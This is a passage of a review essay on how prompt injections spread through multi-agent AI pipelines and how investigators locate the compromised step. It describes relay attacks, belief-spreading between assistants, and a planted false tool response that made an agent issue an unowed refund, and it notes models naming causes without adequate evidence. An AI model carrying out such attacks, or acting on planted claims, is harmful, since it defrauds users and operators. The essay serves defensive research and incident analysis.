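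|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rules only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages added | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Content checks added | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tool access added | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitoring added | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |

Signing the messages between agents had no effect on text that arrived from users or tools, as expected. Some other figures are harder to explain. Paul and Nandy write that the content checks covered every message entering or leaving an agent, yet attacks through those messages succeeded just as often with the checks as without them. The large effect of signatures is also surprising, because a signature proves only which agent sent a message. An agent that has read a hostile page will sign its summary of that page as readily as any other. In the two-agent example, A's signature on its note would be genuine.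 Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 4.2 per cent with all the defences active, but their figures for the four categories average 3.2 per cent when weighted like the baseline.

### The delay between exposure and execution

A monitor could intervene if an agent's behaviour changed some time before it did harm. Wang tested one possible early sign, objective drift, which is the agent's movement away from its assigned task. The drift appeared together with the harmful action, so it may help an investigator afterwards but comes too late as a warning. Classifiers that Wang trained to recognise attacked runs also failed on scenarios they had not seen, scoring between 0.39 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

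How much time a monitor has depends partly on whether the model reasons in writing before it acts. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the step at which the agent first read the injected text, then ran the rest of each task several times. Without written reasoning, the small open model Qwen3-8B often acted in the same step as it read the text, leaving only a single model output between exposure and execution. This happened in 29 per cent of successful attacks on banking tasks and 66 per cent of those on team-chat tasks.

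The repeated runs also showed how much of the outcome was already settled when the agent read the text. Without reasoning, differences between starting points accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so the agent nearly always did the same thing from the same point. With reasoning, this fell to 62 per cent, and more of the outcome depended on what the agent wrote next. In the banking tasks, the first 30 per cent of the reasoning resolved about a third of the remaining uncertainty, and the first 70 per cent resolved about three-fifths.

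An agent's recorded reasoning won't always show that an injection has affected it. In one banking run, the first half of the reasoning showed the agent puzzling over an unclear request and never mentioned the injected instruction or its subject, a password. The agent still carried out the instruction, and did so again in all four reruns from that halfway point.

Reasoning also makes single runs less reliable as evidence. For most models without reasoning, two runs from the same starting point agreed in 90 to 99 per cent of cases. With reasoning, agreement fell to between 65 and 94 per cent. On three of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, Jia and colleagues needed between 3 and 11 runs per task to identify Qwen3-8B's more likely outcome with 90 per cent confidence. Wang's PDF tests had only three runs per condition and left out dedicated reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. Most of today's agents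 reason before acting, so repeating those tests on them would take many more runs.

### What a token can and cannot prove

Injected text can still influence later agents after its token disappears, because a paraphrase or a decision can carry that influence without the token. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents acted on facts that someone had since withdrawn, then recorded their decisions. In all 356 runs, the memory kept the decision as a current, unmarked entry. A filter could therefore remove the withdrawn fact but leave the decision for later agents to act on. The facts were outdated rather than injected, but a decision based on injected text would leave the same kind of entry, with no token in it.

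*Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) examines experimental systems in which agents pass each other their internal numerical states instead of written messages. One agent reads the document and another continues from its state, so a search for a string at that handover would find nothing, whatever had passed through. The researchers also test a defence that assumes the protected model reads the untrusted text itself, which isn't the case in these systems.

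The opposite error is to treat a token in the output as proof that the agent obeyed. An agent may quote a suspicious instruction, including the token, to warn its user about it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) searched replies for injected wording, and in almost all the matches the model mentioned the instruction only to say that it was disregarding it. One attack produced matches in 39 per cent of cases and another in 7 per cent, but the gap reflected how often the models quoted each text, not how often they obeyed. *AgentKillChain* (O'Connor, 2026), a benchmark of 1,800 evaluations, avoids this problem by scoring quotation and refusal separately from unsafe action.

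Wang acknowledges this possible error and found no case of it among the 22 text runs inspected by hand, but the inspection did not cover the PDF runs. In the PDF runs, an attack counted as successful if the token appeared in the report that agent B sent, and B's job was to report what the memory contained. In one or both of Claude Haiku's two failures, B may therefore have mentioned the token without following the instruction.

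The choice of task and attack also limits the results. Every run involved summarising a document and then writing a report, and the injected texts were undisguised commands. Claude resisted all of them, but this does not show that it is immune to injection in general. VentureBeat reported in spring 2026 that attackers hijacked Anthropic's then newest model in 31.5 per cent of attempts in a browser before safeguards took effect. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announced an automated attacker to which OpenAI's earlier models were highly vulnerable, although its latest models had already reached the ceiling of common robustness tests.

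### Larger studies of relay

Two studies from later in 2026 used newer models and longer chains. They counted what agents kept in their memories, including paraphrases, so their measurements did not depend on an exact string.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) put six coding agents to work on a shared project and gave one of them a belief to spread, such as a devotion to whale conservation or to AI supremacy. That agent could only send messages. Another model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly argued for the belief. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Harmless beliefs spread more widely.

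Few agents became infected when the belief first had to pass through one intermediate agent to reach the others. This is partly because the researchers had developed the messages in a team where the first agent could contact everyone, so the messages had not been selected for surviving a second handover. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. However, their agents spread ideas by persuasion, and a warning about persuasive ideas may help less against an instruction that looks like part of the job.

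*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found much longer chains. It simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, in which each person had a personal assistant with private memory. Text passed between assistants only when their users shared files, and one file in each group contained injected text. A hop is one transfer to a new assistant, and the table shows how often the attacker's goal travelled at least a given number of hops.

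| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

Some drops in this table occurred because the simulation ended while many chains were still spreading, not because the assistants resisted the attack. After the researchers corrected for this, DeepSeek's chains had a 98 per cent chance of continuing at each hop and Luna's had a 71 per cent chance. At 71 per cent, about half of the surviving chains die out every two hops. The attack also had advantages that a real one might lack. The researchers tuned it separately for each model, which took 4,002 development jobs for Luna, and in the main tests it had outside help to keep its wording intact. Without that help, the text degraded at each hop as assistants summarised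 and paraphrased it.

Infected assistants passed the attacker's belief into 69 per cent of the files they later wrote, but the exact instruction into only 55 per cent. At least 14 per cent of the files therefore carried the belief without the original wording, and a search for that wording would have missed them.

Wang also found that injected text disappears mainly when agents write, but the two studies measured different kinds of writing. Wang's Claude models dropped the token when they saved notes on a document they had just read. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants that read an infected file usually saved the attacker's goal, in 69 per cent of cases for Luna and 100 per cent for DeepSeek. The loss came later, when they wrote new documents on other subjects, and was largest for Luna and Kimi, which passed the goal on about half as often as the average. That study included no Claude model,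 so it can't show whether Claude's filtering would still work against a stronger attack.

In larger simulations with 30 assistants, more than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of the transfers. Each of the three assistants that spread the text furthest was the one whose files the most others read. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or through other assistants, to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing one assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the file was still in circulation and could reinfect that assistant.

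## What "the point where control was lost" can mean

Token counts show how far injected text travelled, but not which step to blame for the outcome. When an agent makes a payment it should not have made, and its owner asks where the system lost control, the question could be about any of five steps:

- the first step at which a model reads the injected text, which is the entry point;
- the first step that stores the text or passes it on, in its original words or others;
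- the first decision that departs from what the user authorised;
- the last step at which a check could still have prevented the harm;
- the first harmful effect.

### A refund that nobody owed

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which these are five different steps. An agent had to reconcile a shop's refunds with its orders, payments and returns. In a normal run, it issued two refunds that were due and flagged another order as already refunded. The researchers then reran the task from the same starting state and changed only the refund tool's response to the first refund. They added a short summary at the end, stating that the earlier refund on the flagged order had bounced and never reached the customer.

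This was false. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, accepted the claim and issued a third refund of $3,612.59, three steps after the claim had entered the run. It then finished its task and listed the extra refund in its report as a correction. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved. Liu and colleagues selected their cases from attacks that had worked, so this one shows that such an attack can succeed, but not how often.

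| Meaning | Refund case | Agents A and B | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | The agent reads the response to the first refund | A reads the web page | Removing the source |
| First storage or passing on | The agent repeats the claim in a message of its own | A writes its summary to memory | Repairing a component |
| First unauthorised decision | The agent decides to refund the flagged order | B decides to send the email | Assigning responsibility |
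| Last chance for a check | The refund tool has the request but has not acted on it | The mail tool has the request but has not acted on it | Placing a check |
| First harmful effect | The payment goes out | The email goes out | Measuring damage |

### Why the purpose matters

Anyone who wants to stop the attack from happening again needs the first reading, because it leads to whoever planted the text. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the injection source, such as a web page, from the injection point, the tool call that fetched it. In the refund case, the injection point is the first refund call. The source is whatever allowed an outsider to add text to the tool's response, and the agent's log may not show that. But an agent has not yet lost control when it reads hostile text, since in this case it could still have reported the false summary as suspicious.

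The agent's message is more useful for deciding what to repair. Until then, the claim had appeared only in a tool's response. The message restated it in the agent's own words, which gave less reason to doubt it in later steps. The agent had checked three details that a competent forger would get right, but apparently not whether the customer had received the money, which was the detail that mattered. The shop's payment record still listed the order as refunded. Liu and colleagues count this as a conflict with the claim, though a refund that bounced later might leave the same entry. The record was a good reason to ask the payment processor, but it did not prove the claim false. A sensible repair would require the agent to confirm with the processor before treating any refund as failed.

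Paying the refund again broke a rule, but believing that it had bounced did not, so questions of responsibility start with the decision to pay. Yao and colleagues check each tool call's action, target and any constraints against the user's request. By that standard, issuing a refund was an allowed action, but the flagged order was not an allowed target. This check identifies the component that exceeded its authority, but not the person to blame. The attacker is the obvious candidate, but the developer who let the agent issue refunds without approval may share the blame, as may whoever ran a tool whose responses could include a stranger's text.

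With two agents, even the first unauthorised decision can be hard to identify, because it depends on how precisely someone defined A's job. If A's job was to summarise everything on the page, A did its job correctly by repeating the stranger's instruction, and B made the first unauthorised decision. If A's job was to report only competitors' prices, A had already departed from its task when it included the instruction.

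The last chance to check the refund came after the agent had written the request and before the tool carried it out. By then the order, amount and payee were fixed, and the conflicting payment record was available. Liu and colleagues built an automatic auditor for this point. When the last chance comes depends on the system as much as on the attack. If the processor held each refund for a day and allowed cancellations, it would come a day later. A missing check at that step does not mean the step caused the harm, because the last chance exists whether or not any component made a mistake there.

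Measuring damage requires finding the first harmful effect, which may not be the one that somebody notices. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a web page leads an agent to register an attacker's access key with a code-hosting account and later to clear the agent's working memory. Auditors who examine events only from the cleared memory onward would leave the attacker's key in place. In the refund case, the damage includes both the payment and the report, because a bookkeeper might rely on the report's description of the payment as a correction.

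The five steps can coincide or come in a different order. An agent might leak a file first and save the injected text afterwards, and a short attack may involve no storage. A repair team could therefore fix the wrong component if the incident report gives only "the point of compromise".

A single action can have several origins. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. An auditor who asks for the most important earlier step could get either answer, so the question has to specify which part of the action needs explaining.

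### Would it have happened without the text?

Each of the five meanings picks out a step, but an investigator also has to show that the injected text led to the harm. The usual test is counterfactual: the investigator asks whether the action would have happened without the text. Liu, Han and colleagues use a version of this test, attributing an action's effect to injected text if the agent would not have proposed that effect in an attack-free run of the same task, or would have proposed it with different details. The refund clearly meets this test, since the agent in the normal run flagged the order and paid nothing.

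One pair of runs is weak evidence, however, because a model can act differently each time, as it did in Jia and colleagues' repeated runs. Liu, Han and colleagues therefore require both a difference between the two runs and evidence in the log that links the injected text to the result.

The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, proposed a version for chancy events. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains it, an event E depends on an earlier event C if, without C, the chance of E would have been much lower than it actually was. For an agent, this means comparing

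P(action with the text) and P(action without the text),

which takes repeated runs of each kind. Suppose the agent issued the refund in 90 per cent of runs with the false claim and 10 per cent without it. The claim would clearly matter, but nobody could be certain that a particular refund would not have happened anyway.

The test also identifies too many causes. The third refund would not have happened without the false claim, but it also would not have happened without the user's request or the agent's permission to issue refunds. Even the first, legitimate refund counts as a cause, because the false claim arrived in the response to it. Yao and colleagues make the same criticism of tracing methods that remove parts of the context one at a time, saying that these methods can report legitimate operations as possible sources.

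People usually narrow such a list by asking who failed to do what they should have done. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers, and the flowers die. The flowers would have lived if either had watered them, but most people blame only the gardener, whose job it was. An investigator who blames the false claim and not the user's request makes the same kind of judgement. That judgement relies on a standard for who had authority to influence the payment, which the counterfactual test doesn't supply.

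### When the simple test fails

The test can also miss real causes. Suppose A reads two pages that contain the same false claim, and either page alone is enough to make B send a harmful email. If an investigator removes only one page, B still sends the email because of the other. The test therefore identifies neither page as a cause, although B would not have sent the email if both had been absent.

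Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss the same problem with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. They describe a situation by equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. Let T₁ and T₂ be 1 if the first and second texts are present and 0 if not, and let E be 1 if B sends the email. When either text is enough,

E = T₁ or T₂.

With both texts present, changing T₁ to 0 leaves E at 1, so Halpern and Pearl let the investigator change other parts of the situation before applying the test. If T₂ is set to 0, E is 1 with the first text and 0 without it, which means the email then depends on the first text. They also require that the change to T₂ not affect the outcome while the first text is in place. This change meets that requirement, so the first text is a cause, and the second is a cause by the same reasoning.

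Lewis is less sure, and sets such symmetrical cases aside in *Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000) because it is unclear whether each is a cause or only the two together. The disagreement matters little for clean-up, because the operator has to remove both pages either way. It matters more for blame, since whoever planted one page could argue that the email would have been sent without it.

In other cases the harm needs both texts. One might supply a false fact and the other a rule that tells B what to do about such a fact, so that

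E = T₁ and T₂.

Removing either text now prevents the email, so the simple test correctly identifies both as causes. But it treats each as fully responsible and doesn't show how to divide the responsibility between them. It also doesn't show whether both texts are hostile. The rule might be the company's own policy, and deleting it would prevent the email but leave the false fact in memory.

The hardest cases are those where one cause pre-empts another. Suppose B finds a note from A in the shared memory and sends the email. A second note with the same claim is next in the queue, and B would have acted on it without the first. The simple test rules out the first note as a cause because B would have sent the email anyway, even though B did act on that note.

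Halpern and Pearl describe two fires approaching a house, where the first to arrive burns it down. If firefighters had stopped the second fire in time, whether the house burned would have depended on the first. Similarly, the email would depend on the first note if someone had deleted the second before B could read it. But the email would also depend on the second note if A had never written the first. Halpern and Pearl exclude that case because it interferes with the process that actually produced the result. To apply their rule, an investigator needs to know which note B acted on, but may be running the test to find that out.

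Timing does not always help, because B may have both notes in its context at once. Lewis discusses a sergeant and a major who shout the same order at the same moment. The soldiers hear both, but they advance because of the major, whom they must obey if the two conflict. Nothing interrupts the sergeant's order on its way to them. B might be in a similar position if a user message and a stored note made the same request and B gave priority to the user.

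Lewis's solution is to ask what would have happened if each order had been slightly different. If the major had shouted something else, the soldiers would have done something else, whereas a change in the sergeant's order would have made no difference. For B, this means asking whether changing a detail in one note, such as a date, would show up in the email. This is more informative than removing the note, but it can count too many things as causes. Lewis admits that a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of a thrown rock, and therefore the way the rock breaks a bottle. Almost anything in a model's context might change a few words of its output, so the investigator has to decide which differences in the email matter.

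The result also depends on what the investigator chooses to model. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, a claim about causes is true only relative to a model of the situation, and only the variables that the model sets out to explain can be causes. If a fire investigator takes oxygen for granted, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire. Similarly, the memory in the two-agent pipeline doesn't record where its entries came from, but a team that models only the page, the agents and the email cannot identify that omission as a cause of the email.

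Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that this makes judgements about causes partly subjective, though they don't think it makes causation itself wholly so. The definition is also unsettled, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revised it again. The practical answer for an incident report is to list the components and conditions the investigators considered, so that readers can see what they left out.

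### Obeying an instruction or believing a false claim

In most of the attacks described so far, an agent followed an instruction that it should only have read. But in the refund case, according to the published account, the injected text contained a claim about a payment, and the agent decided for itself how to respond. Yao and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an agent treating malicious instructions in outside content as instructions for its own behaviour. Read strictly, that definition excludes the refund case, though it would fit a broader definition in which injected text changes what a model does without the authority to do so.

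Liu, Han and colleagues draw a related distinction between taking a value from a text and letting the text influence a decision. An agent that copies the refund amount from the tool's response is using the response as ordinary data. If it treats the response's statement that the order was unpaid as grounds for another refund, the text is influencing its decision. The same words can be used either way, and for an agent whose job is to issue refunds that are due, "unpaid" has almost the same effect as an instruction to issue one.

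There is a good case that the system did not lose control at any particular moment. The agent pursued the user's goal throughout, checked the claim against records and drew a conclusion that would have been reasonable if the claim had been true. If a clerk pays a forged invoice, people say the clerk was deceived, not that someone took control of the clerk. On this view, the agent had bad information and an inadequate way to check it, but there was no moment when it began to obey the attacker.

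On one view, control passed to the attacker when the agent accepted the claim as grounds for a refund, even though the agent obeyed no instruction. The attack's designer, in this case an AI model, had chosen the intended result before the run began and had written the text to suit how the agent usually worked. The user wanted the agent to pay only what the shop owed, but once the agent accepted the claim, the attacker's text determined whether the shop would pay a third time. Whoever could add text to a tool's response had no authority to decide that, just as a stranger has no authority to give the agent orders.

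The second answer is better for deciding whether an attack took place. If deception did not count as an attack, an attacker could avoid the label by rewriting each instruction as a false statement. Attackers would have good reason to, since planted facts worked better than planted actions in Xie and colleagues' tests. But the first answer is better for deciding what to fix. Training the agent to ignore instructions in tool results would not have prevented the third refund, but requiring confirmation from the payment processor probably would have.

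The second answer also has an awkward consequence. If the payment processor had sent the same false summary by mistake, the agent would have read it, checked the same details and issued the same refund, but most people would call that an error rather than a loss of control. The two runs would differ only in where the text came from, which the agent's behaviour doesn't show.

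## Why the evidence often fails to identify the compromised stage

An investigator may know which step to look for, such as the first unauthorised decision, and still be unable to find it. Six features of agent pipelines and their records make the step hard to identify. Some would affect any pipeline, however careful its record-keeping, while others are logging gaps that a developer could close.

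### Different histories can end the same way

Suppose a stranger's page contains an instruction for agent A, and agent B never sends the harmful email. This outcome doesn't show which agent stopped the attack. A may have left the instruction out of its summary, as the Claude models did in Wang's canary tests, or B may have read it and not acted on it, as GPT-4o-mini usually did. The company could safely replace B with a weaker model if A stopped the attack, but the same change could be dangerous if B did.

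The same harmful outcome can also come from different stages. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) simulated pipelines that had to update one record, such as an order. In each faulty run, they made one component choose a valid reference to the wrong record, and later components correctly followed that reference and updated the wrong record. The faulty runs came in pairs that differed only in which component made the bad choice. When Zhu and Pu hid the content of that choice, the visible records of the two runs were identical, character for character, so nobody could do better than guess which component was at fault.

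In practice, investigators have more evidence than the outcome alone. Given the complete records, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each named the exact step in 97.2 per cent of faulty runs, although Qwen 3.7 Max did so in only 33.8 per cent. Whether two histories can be told apart therefore depends on which records the operator keeps.

### Ordinary work depends on outside text

B can't report competitors' prices without using text from competitors' pages, so every harmless email it has sent depended on a web page, just as a harmful one might. Liu, Han and colleagues point out that legitimate actions often depend on data an attacker could influence, so neither exposure to such data nor dependence on it is enough to justify blocking an action in advance. For the same reason, neither is enough for an investigator to conclude afterwards that B was compromised.

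*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how weak exposure to an attack is as evidence. The researchers examined saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. They assigned a basic attack, or a version that also asked the agent to conceal it, to 432 of these runs, and the attack text reached the agent in 378. Using fixed rules about what the user had authorised, they identified 18 incidents among the 432. The rules could not classify another 161 runs, so the true number may be higher, but 253 runs were clearly not incidents.

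Perhaps the investigator should ask what the outside text determined, rather than whether the output depended on it. For example, a competitor's page may be allowed to supply a price but not the recipient of an email. This test is better, but it works only if someone has specified what each source may determine, and users often leave that open.

### A compromised run can look normal

Liu, Han and colleagues collected 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex in which the agent continued its main task and delivered the type of result the user wanted. They kept only attacks of this kind, so the collection doesn't show how common such attacks are. In MemHarmBench, however, more than half of eligible episodes also showed no visible anomaly. The individual steps can look harmless too, as in the refund case, where each step was part of the agent's job.

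Zhu and Pu's results suggest that it is hard to trace harm back to its source, even after someone has noticed it. When they reduced the records to fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, all five models still detected nearly every failure, scoring at least 99.5 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But the models named the step where the fault began in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. In 99 per cent of their answers, they blamed the visible damage, which was the update to the wrong record. The component that made the update had only followed the reference it received. An investigator who blames the mail tool for B's email makes the same mistake.

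### Summaries break the trail

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) point out in *CoLFA* that agents repeat, paraphrase and modify text as they pass it on, which makes key details harder to find and compare. However, an attack that sends a file to a particular address works only if that address reaches the mail tool unchanged. Luo and colleagues use such details to connect steps in a log, looking for numbers, identifiers and distinctive phrases that recur but were not in the original task. An injection that convinces an agent that a certain supplier is reliable may leave no text that is as easy to search for.

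Even when a value survives, investigators may not be able to tell which record it came from, because several records can contain it. Yun and colleagues selected 64 actions from their saved runs and asked two models which earlier records contained a given value, such as an account number, and which of those records the agent had cited. The agents cited their inputs by short labels such as "in-3", and in one condition the researchers withheld the table that linked labels to records. Claude Sonnet still found every record that contained the value. In 28 cases, nobody could have determined which record the agent had cited without the table, but Sonnet named one in 26 of them and was right in 22. A test that scored only correct answers would therefore have rewarded guessing. In a real investigation, there would be no answer key to show which of those 26 answers were correct.

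An agent's own citations are also poor evidence of what influenced it. In a smaller set of runs that used published attack texts, Yun and colleagues found four incidents in which they could link the harmful action to an earlier input. In all four, the agent did not cite the attacker's text as a basis for its first harmful action, although in two it had cited that text earlier.

### Records are incomplete

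Liu, Han and colleagues exclude agents' reasoning from their audits because different systems record it inconsistently. The shared memory in the two-agent pipeline doesn't record who wrote its entries. When agents belong to different organisations, each operator sees only part of the run. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, note that an investigator may see only the outputs of an agent on an external platform. They reviewed 184 failed runs from an existing benchmark and judged that in at least 21 per cent of them, developers could not reliably locate the failure from outputs alone.

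*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes how such a gap in the log hindered an investigation. A user of GPT-Researcher, an application that gathers sources and writes research reports, complained that one report was wrong. The analyst considered three explanations: the model had made something up, someone had altered a web page, or someone had poisoned the application's document collection. The log listed the research plan, the pages visited and the requests to the model, which was enough for the analyst to settle on the document collection. But it did not record which function call had loaded the bad document. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content, and the analyst could use the log to rule out only 377. Checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

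Logs often omit the events needed to identify the compromised stage. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. According to Cai and colleagues, developers often log less because they may not foresee which calls a new kind of attack will make important, and because complete logs slow software down and raise privacy problems. A full log of an email assistant, for example, contains a second copy of its users' mail. Applications also can't log events that happen outside them. If an attacker edits a stored document directly, the application can log only the later retrieval.

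### Models make mistakes without an attacker

Yun and colleagues recorded 23 incidents across all their runs. Five occurred in 262 runs that can serve as a comparison group, a rate of 1.9 per cent. Of these runs, 48 had no attack and 214 had a different type of attack whose text never reached the agent. The other 18 incidents occurred in the 432 runs with the basic or concealed attack, a rate of 4.2 per cent. If agents made unprovoked errors equally often in both groups, about 8 of those 18 would have happened anyway. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but they show the danger of assuming that hostile text found in a log caused the harm.

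Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger's address, are so useful to an attacker that they are unlikely to be accidents. But a wrong price or a duplicate refund could result from either false information planted by an attacker or a simple error, and planting false information is among the most effective attacks.

Rerunning the task with and without the suspicious text should help separate the two. Yun and colleagues tried this with the one incident that qualified. The harmful action did not recur in two unchanged reruns or in two without the text, so the experiment could not show whether the text had mattered.

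### A worked example

Suppose agent B has sent a harmful email, and an investigator considers four explanations: agent A relayed an instruction during this run, someone planted a memory entry in an earlier run, B read a hostile tool result, or B made an error. The numbers below are invented.

The investigator first finds a suspicious entry in the shared memory, with no author. Such an entry is very likely if the cause was relay or earlier planting (0.9 each) and unlikely otherwise (0.05 each). Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each explanation. Multiply its starting probability by the chance of finding this evidence if it were true, then divide by the total for all four. For relay, that is

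0.40 × 0.9 ÷ (0.36 + 0.18 + 0.015 + 0.005) = 0.36 ÷ 0.56 = 64 per cent.

The investigator then finds a log showing that A wrote the entry during this run. The probability of finding such a log is 0.95 under the relay explanation and 0.05 under earlier planting, because the log would then have to be wrong or misleading. It is 0.5 under each of the other two explanations, since an entry unrelated to the email could have come from either run.

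| Explanation | At the start | After the memory entry | After the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relayed the instruction in this run | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Someone planted the memory earlier | 20% | 32% | 2% |
| B read a hostile tool result | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| B made an error without any attack | 10% | 1% | 1% |

The memory entry nearly eliminates two other explanations, but it is equally likely under relay and earlier planting. Relay was already twice as likely as earlier planting, and the entry doesn't change that, however incriminating its wording. The log is 19 times as likely under relay as under earlier planting, so it raises the odds in favor of relay from 2:1 to 38:1.

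The starting probabilities matter most when records are poor. If the investigator had started with 20 per cent for relay and 40 per cent for earlier planting, the memory entry alone would have made earlier planting the most likely explanation, at 64 per cent. The log would still have raised relay to 86 per cent. Few operators have enough past incidents to know which starting probabilities are right.

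Without the log, the investigator should report that the evidence leaves two serious possibilities. Zhu and Pu tested whether models would do so by telling five of them to answer that the evidence was insufficient whenever the records fitted more than one origin. With sparse records, no model named an origin. With richer records that still couldn't separate the two origins, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5 per cent. The extra detail seems to have made the models more confident without giving them a better reason to choose. Telling the models to rule out alternative origins before naming one helped GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude, but not DeepSeek or Qwen.

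### How well methods locate ordinary failures

Researchers have studied ordinary failures in multi-agent systems more systematically than attacks. The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and its "decisive error", which the benchmark defines by a counterfactual test. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error is decisive if

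Z(actual run) = 1 and Z(run with that step corrected) = 0,

where the later steps adjust to the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

In 2025, the best method for identifying the right agent had a model read the whole log at once, and it succeeded in 53.5 per cent of cases. The best method for identifying the right step showed the model the log one step at a time, and it succeeded in 14.2 per cent. Random guessing would have found the right step about 11.6 per cent of the time, averaged over the benchmark's two parts, so the step result was barely better than chance.

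Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, because an agent usually acts many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can pick the wrong step and still get the agent right. For the harmful email, correctly naming agent B would not show whether B went wrong when it read the memory, read a tool result or decided what to send.

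Results improved a great deal in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used the results of which others, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach and also looks for agents stuck in loops. Chen and colleagues built a separate benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs, complete inputs and the means to rerun each system.

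| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of each kind | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, both parts combined | Who&When | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | TraceElephant | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro (300 runs) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

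The last row looks much better, but its errors are artificial. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro starts from successful runs, injects one error into each and keeps those that then fail. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on both kinds of failure. The method found the exact step in 90.9 per cent of runs with injected errors, but only 27.1 per cent of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

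*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) likely explains part of this gap. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, which supply 57 per cent of its text runs, a simple classifier found the faulty step 95 to 100 per cent of the time from each step's reasoning alone. It could not check whether a step contradicted an earlier one, so it must have picked up traces of the injection itself. In one system, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stopped at the injected error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. They did not test Duan and colleagues' method, but it also scores steps separately by their words and characters. Its results on natural failures are a better guide to what it could do in an investigation.

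Even the answers treated as correct are open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper concludes that several answers can be valid at once, and that benchmarks with a single answer have made models look worse than they are. Disagreement is probably less of a problem for some kinds of work. The annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) agreed almost perfectly on customer-service tasks, scoring 0.91 where 1 is complete agreement, but less well on long programming tasks (0.67).

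Some disagreements about which stage failed come from differing definitions. Suppose an agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Under Who&When's definition, the first agent would be at fault, because correcting the invention would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run was recoverable until the checker failed. The same disagreement arises if an agent relays an injected instruction that a memory filter should have removed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, reports that the field has no agreed definition of the fault it is trying to locate.

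Attacks are likely to be harder to investigate than the failures in these benchmarks. The benchmarks contain only runs already known to have failed, whereas a hijacked agent may still complete its task. An attacker may also try to hide the cause, which nobody does in the benchmarks.

### What logs need to contain

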